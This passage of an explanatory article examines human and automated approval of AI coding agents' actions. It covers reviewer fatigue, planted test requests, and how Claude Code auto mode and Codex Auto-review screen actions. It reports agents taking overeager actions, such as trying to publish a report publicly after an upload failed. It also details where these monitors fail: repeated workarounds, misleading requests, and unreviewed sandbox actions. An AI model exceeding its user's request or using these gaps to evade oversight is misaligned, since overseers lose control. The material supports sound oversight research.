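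Later studies differ on whether people or agents are easier to manipulate. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), manipulative designs succeeded in 31% to 33% of tasks done by people and more than 70% of those done by agents. *SusBench* (2025) found that 29 people and five agents avoided such designs at similar rates. Neither result shows whether a person supervising an agent does better than either alone.

### One request, before and after

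In the invoice scenario, a typical request might read, "The agent wants to send an email. Reason: share the completed reconciliation with the auditor. Allow or deny?" A better version, with invented details, could look like this.

| Part of the request | Revised text |
|---|---|
| Your instruction | "Send the auditor summary totals only." |
| Action | Email report.csv to the outside auditor |
| Effect | The auditor will receive 1,240 individual invoice rows |
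| Can you undo it? | No, not after sending |
| Evidence from the file system | The agent copied the rows from the supplier ledger at step 6, after opening a vendor's note. Open the file or step 6 |
| Your choices | Send; do not send this file; do not share invoice rows in any form; stop the agent |

The instruction comes first, in the user's own words, so that the reviewer doesn't have to remember it. The action line specifies the file and recipient because "share the completed reconciliation" could describe either the totals or the raw data. The effect comes next, so a reviewer who reads only the first three lines can see the danger, which is that the request would share individual rows instead of summary totals.

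The line about undoing the action shows the reviewer that a mistake would be permanent, so it is worth opening the file. The evidence comes from the file system, and the reviewer can check it through the links. If the software could not trace where the rows came from, it should write "origin unknown" rather than leave a blank, which might look reassuring. The agent's own reason could still appear lower down, labelled as its account, because it may help the reviewer understand what went wrong.

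The old "deny" button would have stopped this email but left the agent free to paste the same rows into another email. Refusing to share the rows "in any form" prevents that if the software also applies the refusal to later actions. Stopping the agent is a separate choice, and probably the right one here, because the vendor's note may have given the agent other instructions.

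## Testing reviewers and limiting their load

A clear approval request helps only if the reviewer reads it, and the log of approvals may not show whether they did. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 requests in a month and two of them are harmful. A perfect reviewer would refuse 0.1% of the requests and someone who approves everything without looking would refuse none, so one month's log can't reliably show which kind of reviewer an organisation has. It can learn more by giving reviewers some requests to which it already knows the right answer.

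### Planting a harmful request

In the basic test, an organisation waits until the agent proposes something harmless, changes the text on the reviewer's screen to describe something harmful, and records the reviewer's answer. Approving it does no harm, because only the displayed text has changed. Mitchell and colleagues call this planted item a "canary" and suggest that missing one could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining for the reviewer.

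A reviewer who refuses everything would catch every planted request, so the test also needs harmless requests that look alarming, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages that the agent can download again. The share of these that the reviewer refuses is the false alarm rate that accompanies the catch rate.

The planted requests should resemble mistakes that agents make. Almost anyone who reads a command to erase a whole disk will refuse it. A request to cancel "your job", when the job belongs to a colleague, is a harder test and probably closer to what will go wrong.

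Small tests give imprecise results. If a reviewer refuses 14 of 20 planted requests, the catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. It is therefore safer to draw conclusions about a whole team first, and about individuals only after many tests.

Some fields already treat human review as something to test. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, classes human oversight as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failures need direct evaluation. *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists "mystery shopping" as one option, in which someone deliberately gives reviewers misleading information to check whether the reviewers' input is meaningful.

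### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran this test on a large scale before making automatic mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were being evaluated in a coding study, not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with its automated check's decisions on the same commands.

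The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). The check blocked all but six of the commands that testers refused, as well as 800 that testers had approved.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With so many testers, the 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two percentage points either way. The table also shows that the testers and the check tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Using these testers in addition to the check would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943.

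Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate did not change with session length. The testers' drop looks like approval fatigue, but each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had answered 50 or more prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start.

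Testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Fatigue therefore explains only part of the result, and shorter sessions would not have fixed the rest.

The setting probably explains some of it. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, on projects that were not theirs, and had nothing to lose. Someone who believes a test environment is disposable may see little reason to refuse a destructive command there. A developer whose own unfinished work is at risk might read the commands more carefully.

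The catch rate in real use could be lower for other reasons. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and subtler harm would presumably get through more often. Anthropic used the result to support a change to a product it sells, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

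People did much better in a study of everyday tasks. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people who did not work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve every action refused 59.6% of those that went beyond the tasks and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

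Their answers depended heavily on the action. Thirty of the 34 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, while only seven approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Some may have welcomed the call, so approving it was not necessarily a failure of attention. The requests were in plain language, the whole study took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, far more than a reviewer would normally see.

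The figures of 13.6% and 59.6% are too far apart for either to serve as a general estimate of human catch rates, so an organisation has to test its own reviewers on the kinds of request they handle.

### Confidence after a missed defect

Reviewers can also miss errors in an agent's work even when they check it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it contained an error that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the other two, the code passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

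Participants resolved 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a usable result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high for missed defects as for resolved ones, so asking reviewers whether they feel sure is a poor way to find mistakes. Time was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

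In 65 of the 71 cases, participants made some check beyond the compulsory one, but in 23 of these the check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own work. One defective program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's balance. Testing it with a cancelled charge would not reveal the defect, but testing it with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants produced revealing evidence of this kind in 35 cases, but in five of those they did not realise what it meant.

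A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. These samples are very small, with 12 people in the first group and six in the second. Across the whole study, participants were no better at finding hidden defects after a visible failure than before one (40% compared with 39%). If the effect is real, an annual exercise with planted errors would do little for attention during the rest of the year, and spreading planted requests through ordinary work would be better.

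Feedback may help as well. Participants learned how their first three solutions had done before they started the other three, and the share of hidden defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could also explain the increase, because every participant got feedback before the second round.

Skill in Python mattered more than familiarity with AI agents. Beginners in Python resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than other participants. The overall rate of 39% depends on which defects the researchers chose, since the rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. Participants reviewed finished code, which gave them more to examine and more time than a single command would.

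### Fatigue, bias and loss of skill

Approval fatigue can develop within one session. It makes people careless and leads them to turn off approval requests. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to stop the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* traced 80 of its 290 incident reports to users who had let the agent approve everything automatically. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Requiring approval for every small action may therefore lead users to disable the approval step entirely.

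Automation bias can affect even a fully rested reviewer. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes the usual two types of error: errors of commission, in which someone gives up a correct judgement for a machine's wrong one, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. A reviewer who thinks a refund is unjustified but approves it because the agent proposed it makes an error of commission. Overlooking a password in a file because no warning appeared is an error of omission.

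Evidence that people defer to automated advice predates AI agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises a 1999 flight study in which people cross-checked less and followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves. It also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

However, people do not always defer to machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and measured automation bias at 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups more often made the opposite error of rejecting correct advice. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them less likely to defer to it, whereas someone approving an agent's action usually sees the proposal first.

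Reviewers also change over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on public projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of human programmers' work in the same projects fell over the same period, and the agents' pull requests did not get smaller, so neither general leniency nor smaller pull requests explains the trend.

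Reviewers may have approved more code and commented less because the code improved, which would be a reasonable response. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during the study. The researchers think habit is the likelier explanation, because reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But a reviewer who finds fewer faults will naturally write fewer comments, so this pattern doesn't rule out better code.

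Reviewers can also lose skill over time. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As a machine does more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, but still has to take over when the machine fails. These failures also tend to be rare and difficult, so they require more skill than routine work does.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users who delegate their work look for evidence and reason through problems less often, so the skills they need to judge the agent weaken. The agent may then get worse too. If its developer treats approvals as a sign of success during training, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. The next version would produce more of these, making careless approval even easier.

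One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often partway through a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing.

Their argument is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from other settings. They cite work on aviation and on people who write essays with AI, and they describe some of it as early. None of it measures whether people who approve agents' actions get worse at it over a year. Delegation may also wear skills down more than oversight does. For most users of agents the two go together, because the person who hands over the work also approves it. But someone who reviewed an agent for two hours a day and did the same work by hand for the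 rest might lose very little skill.

### Protecting a reviewer's judgement

A night's sleep may restore a reviewer's attention, but it won't restore a skill the reviewer hasn't used for a year. Mitchell and colleagues list remedies for both problems.

| Problem | Remedies | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Breaks, shifts and moving people between tasks; reviewing related actions together | Needs more people, and a harmful action can hide in a batch |
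| Automation bias | Recording one's own decision before seeing the agent's; answering a question about the assumptions behind an approval | Takes time, and answers can become routine |
| Loss of skill | Regularly doing the task without AI | Gives up some of the time the agent saves |
| Pressure to approve | Choosing reviewers who do not benefit from approval; dropping targets for output | Hard when the user is also the reviewer |

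Asking reviewers to record their own decision before they see the agent's proposal suits a few important actions. For example, the software could ask a reviewer which customer accounts they expect to see on the agent's list of accounts to close, and then show the list. Any difference would stand out. Doing this for every shell command would take longer than writing the commands by hand.

Moving reviewers between tasks also has a drawback, because a new reviewer may not know that the sales team asked for a delay or that a folder holds the only copy of a file. Yu and colleagues recommend rotation for pull requests, where everyone can see the project's history. They also suggest that a second person recheck some of the work whenever one reviewer has approved many items in a row.

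Mitchell and colleagues drew these remedies from research on earlier automation and added a few of their own, but did not test them on people supervising agents. They acknowledge that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI. A company could test whether breaks help its reviewers by comparing the share of planted requests they catch before and after a break.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

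Reducing the number of requests seems the obvious remedy for fatigue, but it lets more actions run without review. Turan uses a simple model to examine this trade-off. The reviewer's reliability *r* is the chance of catching a dangerous request, the load is the number of requests so far, and *C* is how many the reviewer can handle before tiring:

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − *C*))

With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous request among the first 25. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each request. The 45th request is 20 beyond capacity, so *r* = 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6. From the 65th request on, reliability stays at 0.2, so the reviewer catches one dangerous request in five.

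Turan applied this to his set of 125 proposed actions, 83 of which he had labelled as needing approval or blocking. A language model, helped by fixed rules, gave each action a risk score. Actions scoring above a chosen cutoff went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest ran without review. He then varied this cutoff to find what share of actions to send to review so that the least danger got through.

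| Capacity *C* | Best share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a reviewer capacity of 25, sending all 125 actions for review let 57% of the dangerous ones through, because the reviewer caught only one in five of the dangerous actions among the last 60 requests. Sending only 80 actions (64%) let some dangerous ones run without review, but the total share let through fell to 42%.

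In this model, an extra request only lowers the reviewer's chance of catching dangerous requests that come after it. Sending fewer requests therefore helps when it removes harmless ones that would have come before dangerous ones, and the benefit depends on how well the system can tell the two apart. The formula shows this when applied, again with *C* = 25, to 100 actions that include ten evenly spaced dangerous ones.

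| What the reviewer sees | Dangerous actions included | Expected catches |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 actions | 10 | 5.6 |
| 40 actions, after removing 60 harmless ones | 10 | 9.4 |
| 40 actions chosen at random | 4 | 3.8 |

Good sorting raises the number of catches by about two-thirds, while cutting the load at random makes the result worse than reviewing everything. Turan's own sorting was weak on his deliberately difficult set. To avoid missing any dangerous action, it had to send the reviewer nearly all the safe ones too, which helps explain why the best share is as high as 64%.

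Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and he describes the result as a reason to run a human study. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports another simulation, in which each request in a ten-task session makes the next approval more likely. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumed rate of fatigue. An organisation cannot use either simulation to determine how many requests a person can handle in a day.

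Some evidence also suggests that reviewers do not always answer more carefully when they get fewer requests. In Yan's study, a second group of 44 people saw only ten requests instead of 18, because an AI model had approved the other eight actions. The ten included all seven unrequested actions. This group approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that had to answer all 18 requests.

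A third group first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw about 11 requests each and approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People who chose "never" for a kind of action were not asked about it, so the 66.8% leaves out some of the most cautious answers. Eighteen requests may also be too few to tire anyone, in which case a shorter list could not reduce fatigue.

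Turan's reviewer starts out perfect, but Anthropic's testers started with a catch rate of about 17%. If that is what people achieve when fresh, removing all fatigue would raise the overall catch rate only from 13.6% to about 17%. Limiting the load is worthwhile for reviewers who do well at first and then decline. An organisation can check for such reviewers by planting test requests at random points, some within the first ten requests of a session and some after the fiftieth. If the catch rate falls from 80% to 50%, the organisation should shorten sessions or send fewer harmless requests. If it is 20% at both points, the requests may be unclear, or the reviewers may not know enough to judge them.

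### Measures to track

Between tests, an organisation can check its approval log for signs that review has become a formality, though each sign may have an innocent explanation.

| Measure | Possible warning | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Falls to almost nothing | The agent has improved |
| Time per decision | A long script takes as few seconds as a one-line command | The reviewer has seen the same script before |
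| Edits before approval | Reviewers stop correcting details | The agent now gets the details right |
| Results on planted requests | Reviewers miss more of them | The planted requests have become harder |

*The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a proposal for giving agents more autonomy as they prove themselves, acknowledges that a low rate of corrections can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking. An organisation that relaxed its limits whenever corrections became rare could therefore give more autonomy to the agents with the least attentive reviewers.

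Approval rates are more informative when edited approvals are counted separately from unedited ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting its time range or the customer it applies to. The approval rate is 100% and the rate of unedited approvals is zero. An organisation that looked only at the approval rate might decide that the agent no longer needs a reviewer.

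The same work recommends calculating these rates separately for each kind of action. Rates based on fewer decisions are less certain. If reviewers approve nine out of ten actions unedited, the 95% interval around the 90% rate runs from about 56% to nearly 100%, but if they approve 90 out of 100, it runs from 82% to 95%. The work also recommends comparing approvals with later outcomes. If unedited approvals and reversals of approved changes are both rising, the reviewers are probably missing more problems.

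Review time should be measured from when the reviewer opens the request. In Yu and colleagues' study, the median time between an agent submitting a pull request and a reviewer responding rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while the number of comments fell. The requests probably spent most of that time in a queue, so a manager who tracked it could mistake a growing backlog for more careful review. Comparing reviewers with their own past behaviour is also more useful than comparing them with each other, since some people read faster.

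Some proposals attach consequences to these measures. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) treats approvals within seconds, unopened evidence and three months without a refusal as warning signs. If they persist, the agent is no longer allowed to do that kind of task unattended. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose that a bank should not be able to claim that people approve an agent's actions just because its software requires a click. If the log shows that reviewers approve reflexively, the bank would have to classify the agent at the next level of autonomy, where it handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is unsure or meets a defined hazard.

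Measuring reviewers can change how they behave. If they are judged on time per decision, they can leave a request open while doing something else. If they are judged on refusals, they can refuse a few harmless actions each week. Mitchell and colleagues warn that these records are a form of workplace surveillance that managers could reuse to rate employees. Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections and safeguards against punitive use. The ICO recommends logging each time reviewers override an AI decision, with their reasons, and keeping caseloads small enough to give each case enough time. A written reason is harder to fake than a delay, and it helps whoever designs the next set of planted requests.

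Planted requests are the best of these measures because the organisation knows the correct answer in advance. Hsu and colleagues still list as an open question whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work. Reviewers who know about the tests might learn to recognise them, or might refuse suspicious requests only because they expect a test. Basing the tests on real past incidents and changing them often should make them harder to recognise. Refusing because of an expected test matters less, as long as reviewers also refuse the suspicious requests that are real.

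If reviewers keep missing planted deletions even when they are rested and the requests are clear, more tests and breaks are unlikely to make them a reliable safeguard. The organisation should remove the agent's permission to delete those files or check the deletions automatically.

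## Giving routine approvals to an automated check

Coding tools increasingly use a second AI model to answer routine approval requests while the agent keeps working. The best-documented examples are auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code and Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex.

OpenAI and Amazon introduced automated checks because users had already found ways around approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that, in a week of data from Amazon's coding tool Kiro, users approved 97.1% of requests and started 13.4% of sessions with approvals turned off. For many users, the realistic alternative to an automated check is therefore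 little or no review.

### How auto mode handles an action

In one session at Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked it.

The process starts before Claude proposes anything. A separate scan checks each incoming file, web page or command output for text meant to take over the agent. If the scan finds any, it leaves the text in place and adds a warning to treat that text with suspicion and keep to what the user asked for.

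When Claude proposes an action, Claude Code first applies the user's permission rules. It ignores allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because these would let the riskiest commands skip the check. Narrow rules still apply, so a rule that allows a test script could let through a destructive option nobody had thought of. Anthropic offers a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the check, but this adds some delay.

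Publishing a report is neither a read nor an edit inside the project, so it goes to the automated check, which has two stages. The first stage is told to block when in doubt, and it gives a one-word verdict without reasoning. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the second reviews the same material and reasons before deciding. The inputs to the two stages differ only in the final instruction, so the second stage can reuse most of the computation from the first.

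The check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one ("this target is definitely agent-owned") could lead it to a bad decision. It also does not receive the commands' output, because planted instructions usually arrive there. When Anthropic tested adding the explanations and output, the check became worse at catching overeager actions. When the check received only the commands, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

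A drawback of this design is that if the agent cancels "job abc123", the check cannot determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. If the job belonged to a colleague, the check would probably miss that too, unless the user's messages or the command indicated it.

When Claude hands part of a task to another agent, the check reviews the instructions before Claude sends them. The second agent receives those instructions in place of the user's message, so any action they included would look authorised. The check also reviews the second agent's actions when that agent finishes, and adds a warning to the results if something looks wrong.

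The session continues after a blocked action. Claude receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. In the case of the report, it asked the user what to do next. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running from a script with nobody to ask, it stops instead.

### What the second stage gains and loses

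In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for both stages together.

| Test | Cases | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked, in ordinary staff use | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions the first has flagged. It can release these but can't block any others, so adding it can only reduce false alarms and increase misses. Here it released about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the overeager actions the first stage had flagged.

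Suppose ten of 10,000 actions are harmful, the same rate as in the earlier example. The first stage alone would stop about nine of them and roughly 850 harmless ones. Both stages together would stop about eight harmful actions and 40 harmless ones. Adding the second stage therefore lets through about one more harmful action but avoids about 800 false alarms, which saves over 13 hours if each takes a minute. That is worthwhile if someone can repair the damage in an afternoon, but not if the agent has destroyed a production database.

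The 17% is uncertain because it represents about nine misses out of 52, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 30%. The 52 cases also include only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged. Overeager actions that are less obvious to people may also be harder for the check to catch. Anthropic used the same cases to tune the first stage, so the 6.6% is probably too optimistic.

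A 17% miss rate also limits how much protection the three-block rule gives. If an agent tries three different dangerous ways around an obstacle, and the check's errors are independent, there is a 43% chance that at least one attempt gets through. The true figure may be lower, because a check that correctly identifies what the user wants the first time will probably do so again. But each new route the agent tries is still another chance for the check to miss.

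Anthropic judged in March that its auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping permission checks and "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed every action.

### Results after hardening

By August, Anthropic had strengthened the check with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the check more context, such as whether a project is public and whether it contains unsaved work.

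Apollo then tested the check on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The check now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic did more than patch particular examples.

Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use, because the attacks were designed to defeat the check and were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The figure also isn't comparable with March's 17%, which came from real overeager actions. The August results don't include a repeat of that test, so they don't show how much the hardening helped with the mistakes ordinary users are most likely to encounter.

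Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test attacks that use planted instructions. The test ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks turned off. The models resisted almost every attack on their own, so the check could add very little. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. This is better evidence that an automated check can stop attacks, although it concerns a competitor's product. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

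### Harm in real sessions

Tests with planted attacks don't show whether auto mode reduces harm in ordinary work. To study this, Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model scored the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. The model also scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action, to separate requested harm from harm the agent caused on its own initiative.

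Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

Users chose their own mode, so this does not establish that auto mode caused the difference. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual approval for "sensitive work, unfamiliar code". If people follow that advice, manual sessions will more often involve production systems, where the same mistake does more damage. Users' choices could also bias the comparison against auto mode, because people tend to use it for long tasks, which give an agent more time to do something harmful.

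Counting only flagged sessions can also distort the comparison. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 20 of which involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Auto mode would appear more than twice as safe even though the true rates were identical. This could happen if, for example, blocked attempts led the safety systems to flag many auto mode sessions in which nothing went wrong.

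Anthropic has not published how many sessions of each kind were flagged, so outsiders cannot check for this. A stronger study would assign the starting mode at random and compare harm across all sessions. The existing comparison is still useful evidence that removing the human approver would not cause a large increase in serious accidents, since an effect that large would probably have shown up.

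### Auto-review in Codex

Codex relies more on an isolated environment, or sandbox. The agent can read files, edit those in its workspace and run ordinary commands inside the sandbox without review. It has to ask before going further, for instance by using the internet or changing a file elsewhere. Auto-review sends that request to a separate Codex agent instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the limits of the sandbox stay the same.

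Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and the other 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

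The reviewing agent sees more than Claude Code's check does. It receives the user's messages, the visible updates from the agent it reviews, and the relevant commands with their results, but not that agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, although it rarely does. For example, it could find out who owns a job before allowing the agent to cancel it. Because it sees more, the reviewing agent is also more exposed to misleading explanations and planted text.

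In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial overeager actions. When planted instructions caused an agent to try to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data, Auto-review refused 99.3% of the actions. That rate fell to 90.2% when the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewing agent allowed most of the additional actions it missed because it considered them too minor to refuse, and that the researchers often agreed. These rates are not comparable with Anthropic's, because each company used its own test cases and Anthropic's 52 overeager actions were real.

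Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved in real sessions. The remaining 0.9% were not necessarily false alarms, since people approve dangerous requests too.

Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Claude Code's limit on total refusals is 20 per session, which it would reach after about 5,000 harmless actions at a false alarm rate of 0.4%. Codex's second limit responds only to refusals that come close together. A user can overrule a refusal for one exact action, but the retry goes through Auto-review again, which may still refuse it.

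OpenAI reports that its testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Actions inside the sandbox never reach the reviewing agent, so an agent could delete a day's unsaved work there without a review. Trębacz and colleagues also warn against relying on Auto-review to stop a model that is strategically hiding its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless.

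### Defaults and doubtful cases

In August, auto mode was the default on most Claude Code subscriptions. It is now the default on every plan for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions, unless a user or administrator sets another mode. Sessions started by a script still begin with manual approval, according to a November check in the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In Codex, the user is still the reviewer by default and must turn on Auto-review in the desktop app's settings before selecting it.

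Other products give people a different role. In October GitHub (2026) introduced "assisted permissions" for its Copilot coding agent.

| Product | What the model reviews | What happens if it does not approve |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | Most actions other than reads and edits inside the project | Blocks the action; Claude tries a safer way or asks |
| Codex Auto-review | Requests to go beyond the sandbox | Refuses the action; Codex tries a safer way or asks |
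| GitHub Copilot assisted permissions | Requests to run commands, use file paths or open web addresses | Asks the user about anything not clearly safe |
| Kiro "Approve for me" | Actions that the user's own rules do not cover | Blocks what looks unsafe and asks the user when unsure |

Copilot's approach of leaving every doubtful case to a person may not be safer than letting a model decide. If auto mode had passed the 937 dangerous commands it blocked to Anthropic's testers, they would have let 800 of them run.

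Copilot users might do better than the testers because they see fewer requests and know that the model did not classify them as clearly safe. GitHub could test this by planting dangerous requests among them. Kiro avoids part of the problem by blocking the clearest dangers and asking the user only about uncertain cases, where knowing the user's intentions is most likely to help.

### Shared blind spots

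An automated check that replaces the human approver may make the same mistakes as the agent, because the two often come from the same company and may have learned from much of the same material. Vaughan (2026), a developer who writes about Codex, raises this concern about Auto-review and cites data on code reviews suggesting that an AI product writes fewer comments on its own code than on a competitor's. This is weak evidence, because a reviewer can write fewer comments without missing more errors, and reviewing finished code is a different task from approving a command.

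A better reason for concern is that auto mode tends to mistake a vague remark, such as "clean up the PR", for consent. Claude has presumably already misread the remark in the same way, whereas the user knows what they meant. Claude and the check also read the same project instructions file, so an error in it can mislead both.

Both companies try to make the check's judgement more independent. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the check. Trębacz and colleagues argue that training an agent to complete tasks pushes it to treat an approval step as another obstacle, whereas the reviewing agent only has to decide whether the action should run. A check from another company might be more independent still, but neither company has published a test of this.

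People can also share the check's blind spots, as Anthropic's testers did, but a project's owner might catch more of the cases where the check misunderstands what the user wanted.

### Who is responsible

Responsibility for a harmful action is harder to assign when an automated check approved it. If an employee approves a deletion that destroys a customer's records, the log contains the employee's name. When an automated check approves the same deletion, several parties may have contributed. The user may only have kept the default mode, an administrator may have written an exception, and the company that sells the tool supplied the model and most of the rules. Each can reasonably argue that the others share responsibility.

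Manual approval doesn't really solve this problem if the employee clicked without reading. It may also be unfair, because it blames a person who had to make hundreds of decisions a day. An organisation that uses an automated check can instead make someone responsible for the check's settings before anything goes wrong. That person should also review a sample of the actions the check approved, since a list of blocked actions doesn't show the actions it should have blocked but didn't. Codex keeps transcripts of its reviews by default, which makes this sampling easier.

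### Fixed limits or a model's judgement

When Anthropic launched auto mode, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, objected to relying on a model at all. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) wrote that he did not trust AI-based protection against planted instructions because it is "non-deterministic by nature", meaning the same check might block an attack once and allow it the next time. He preferred a sandbox that restricts files and network connections the same way every time. He also pointed out that auto mode let agents install any software package the project already listed, which gives no protection if an attacker has tampered with the package.

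Willison partly changed his view after the August results. He accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people for approval, but noted that it had still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on planted instructions, and he doubted that any version of auto mode could stop every malicious package. He planned to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

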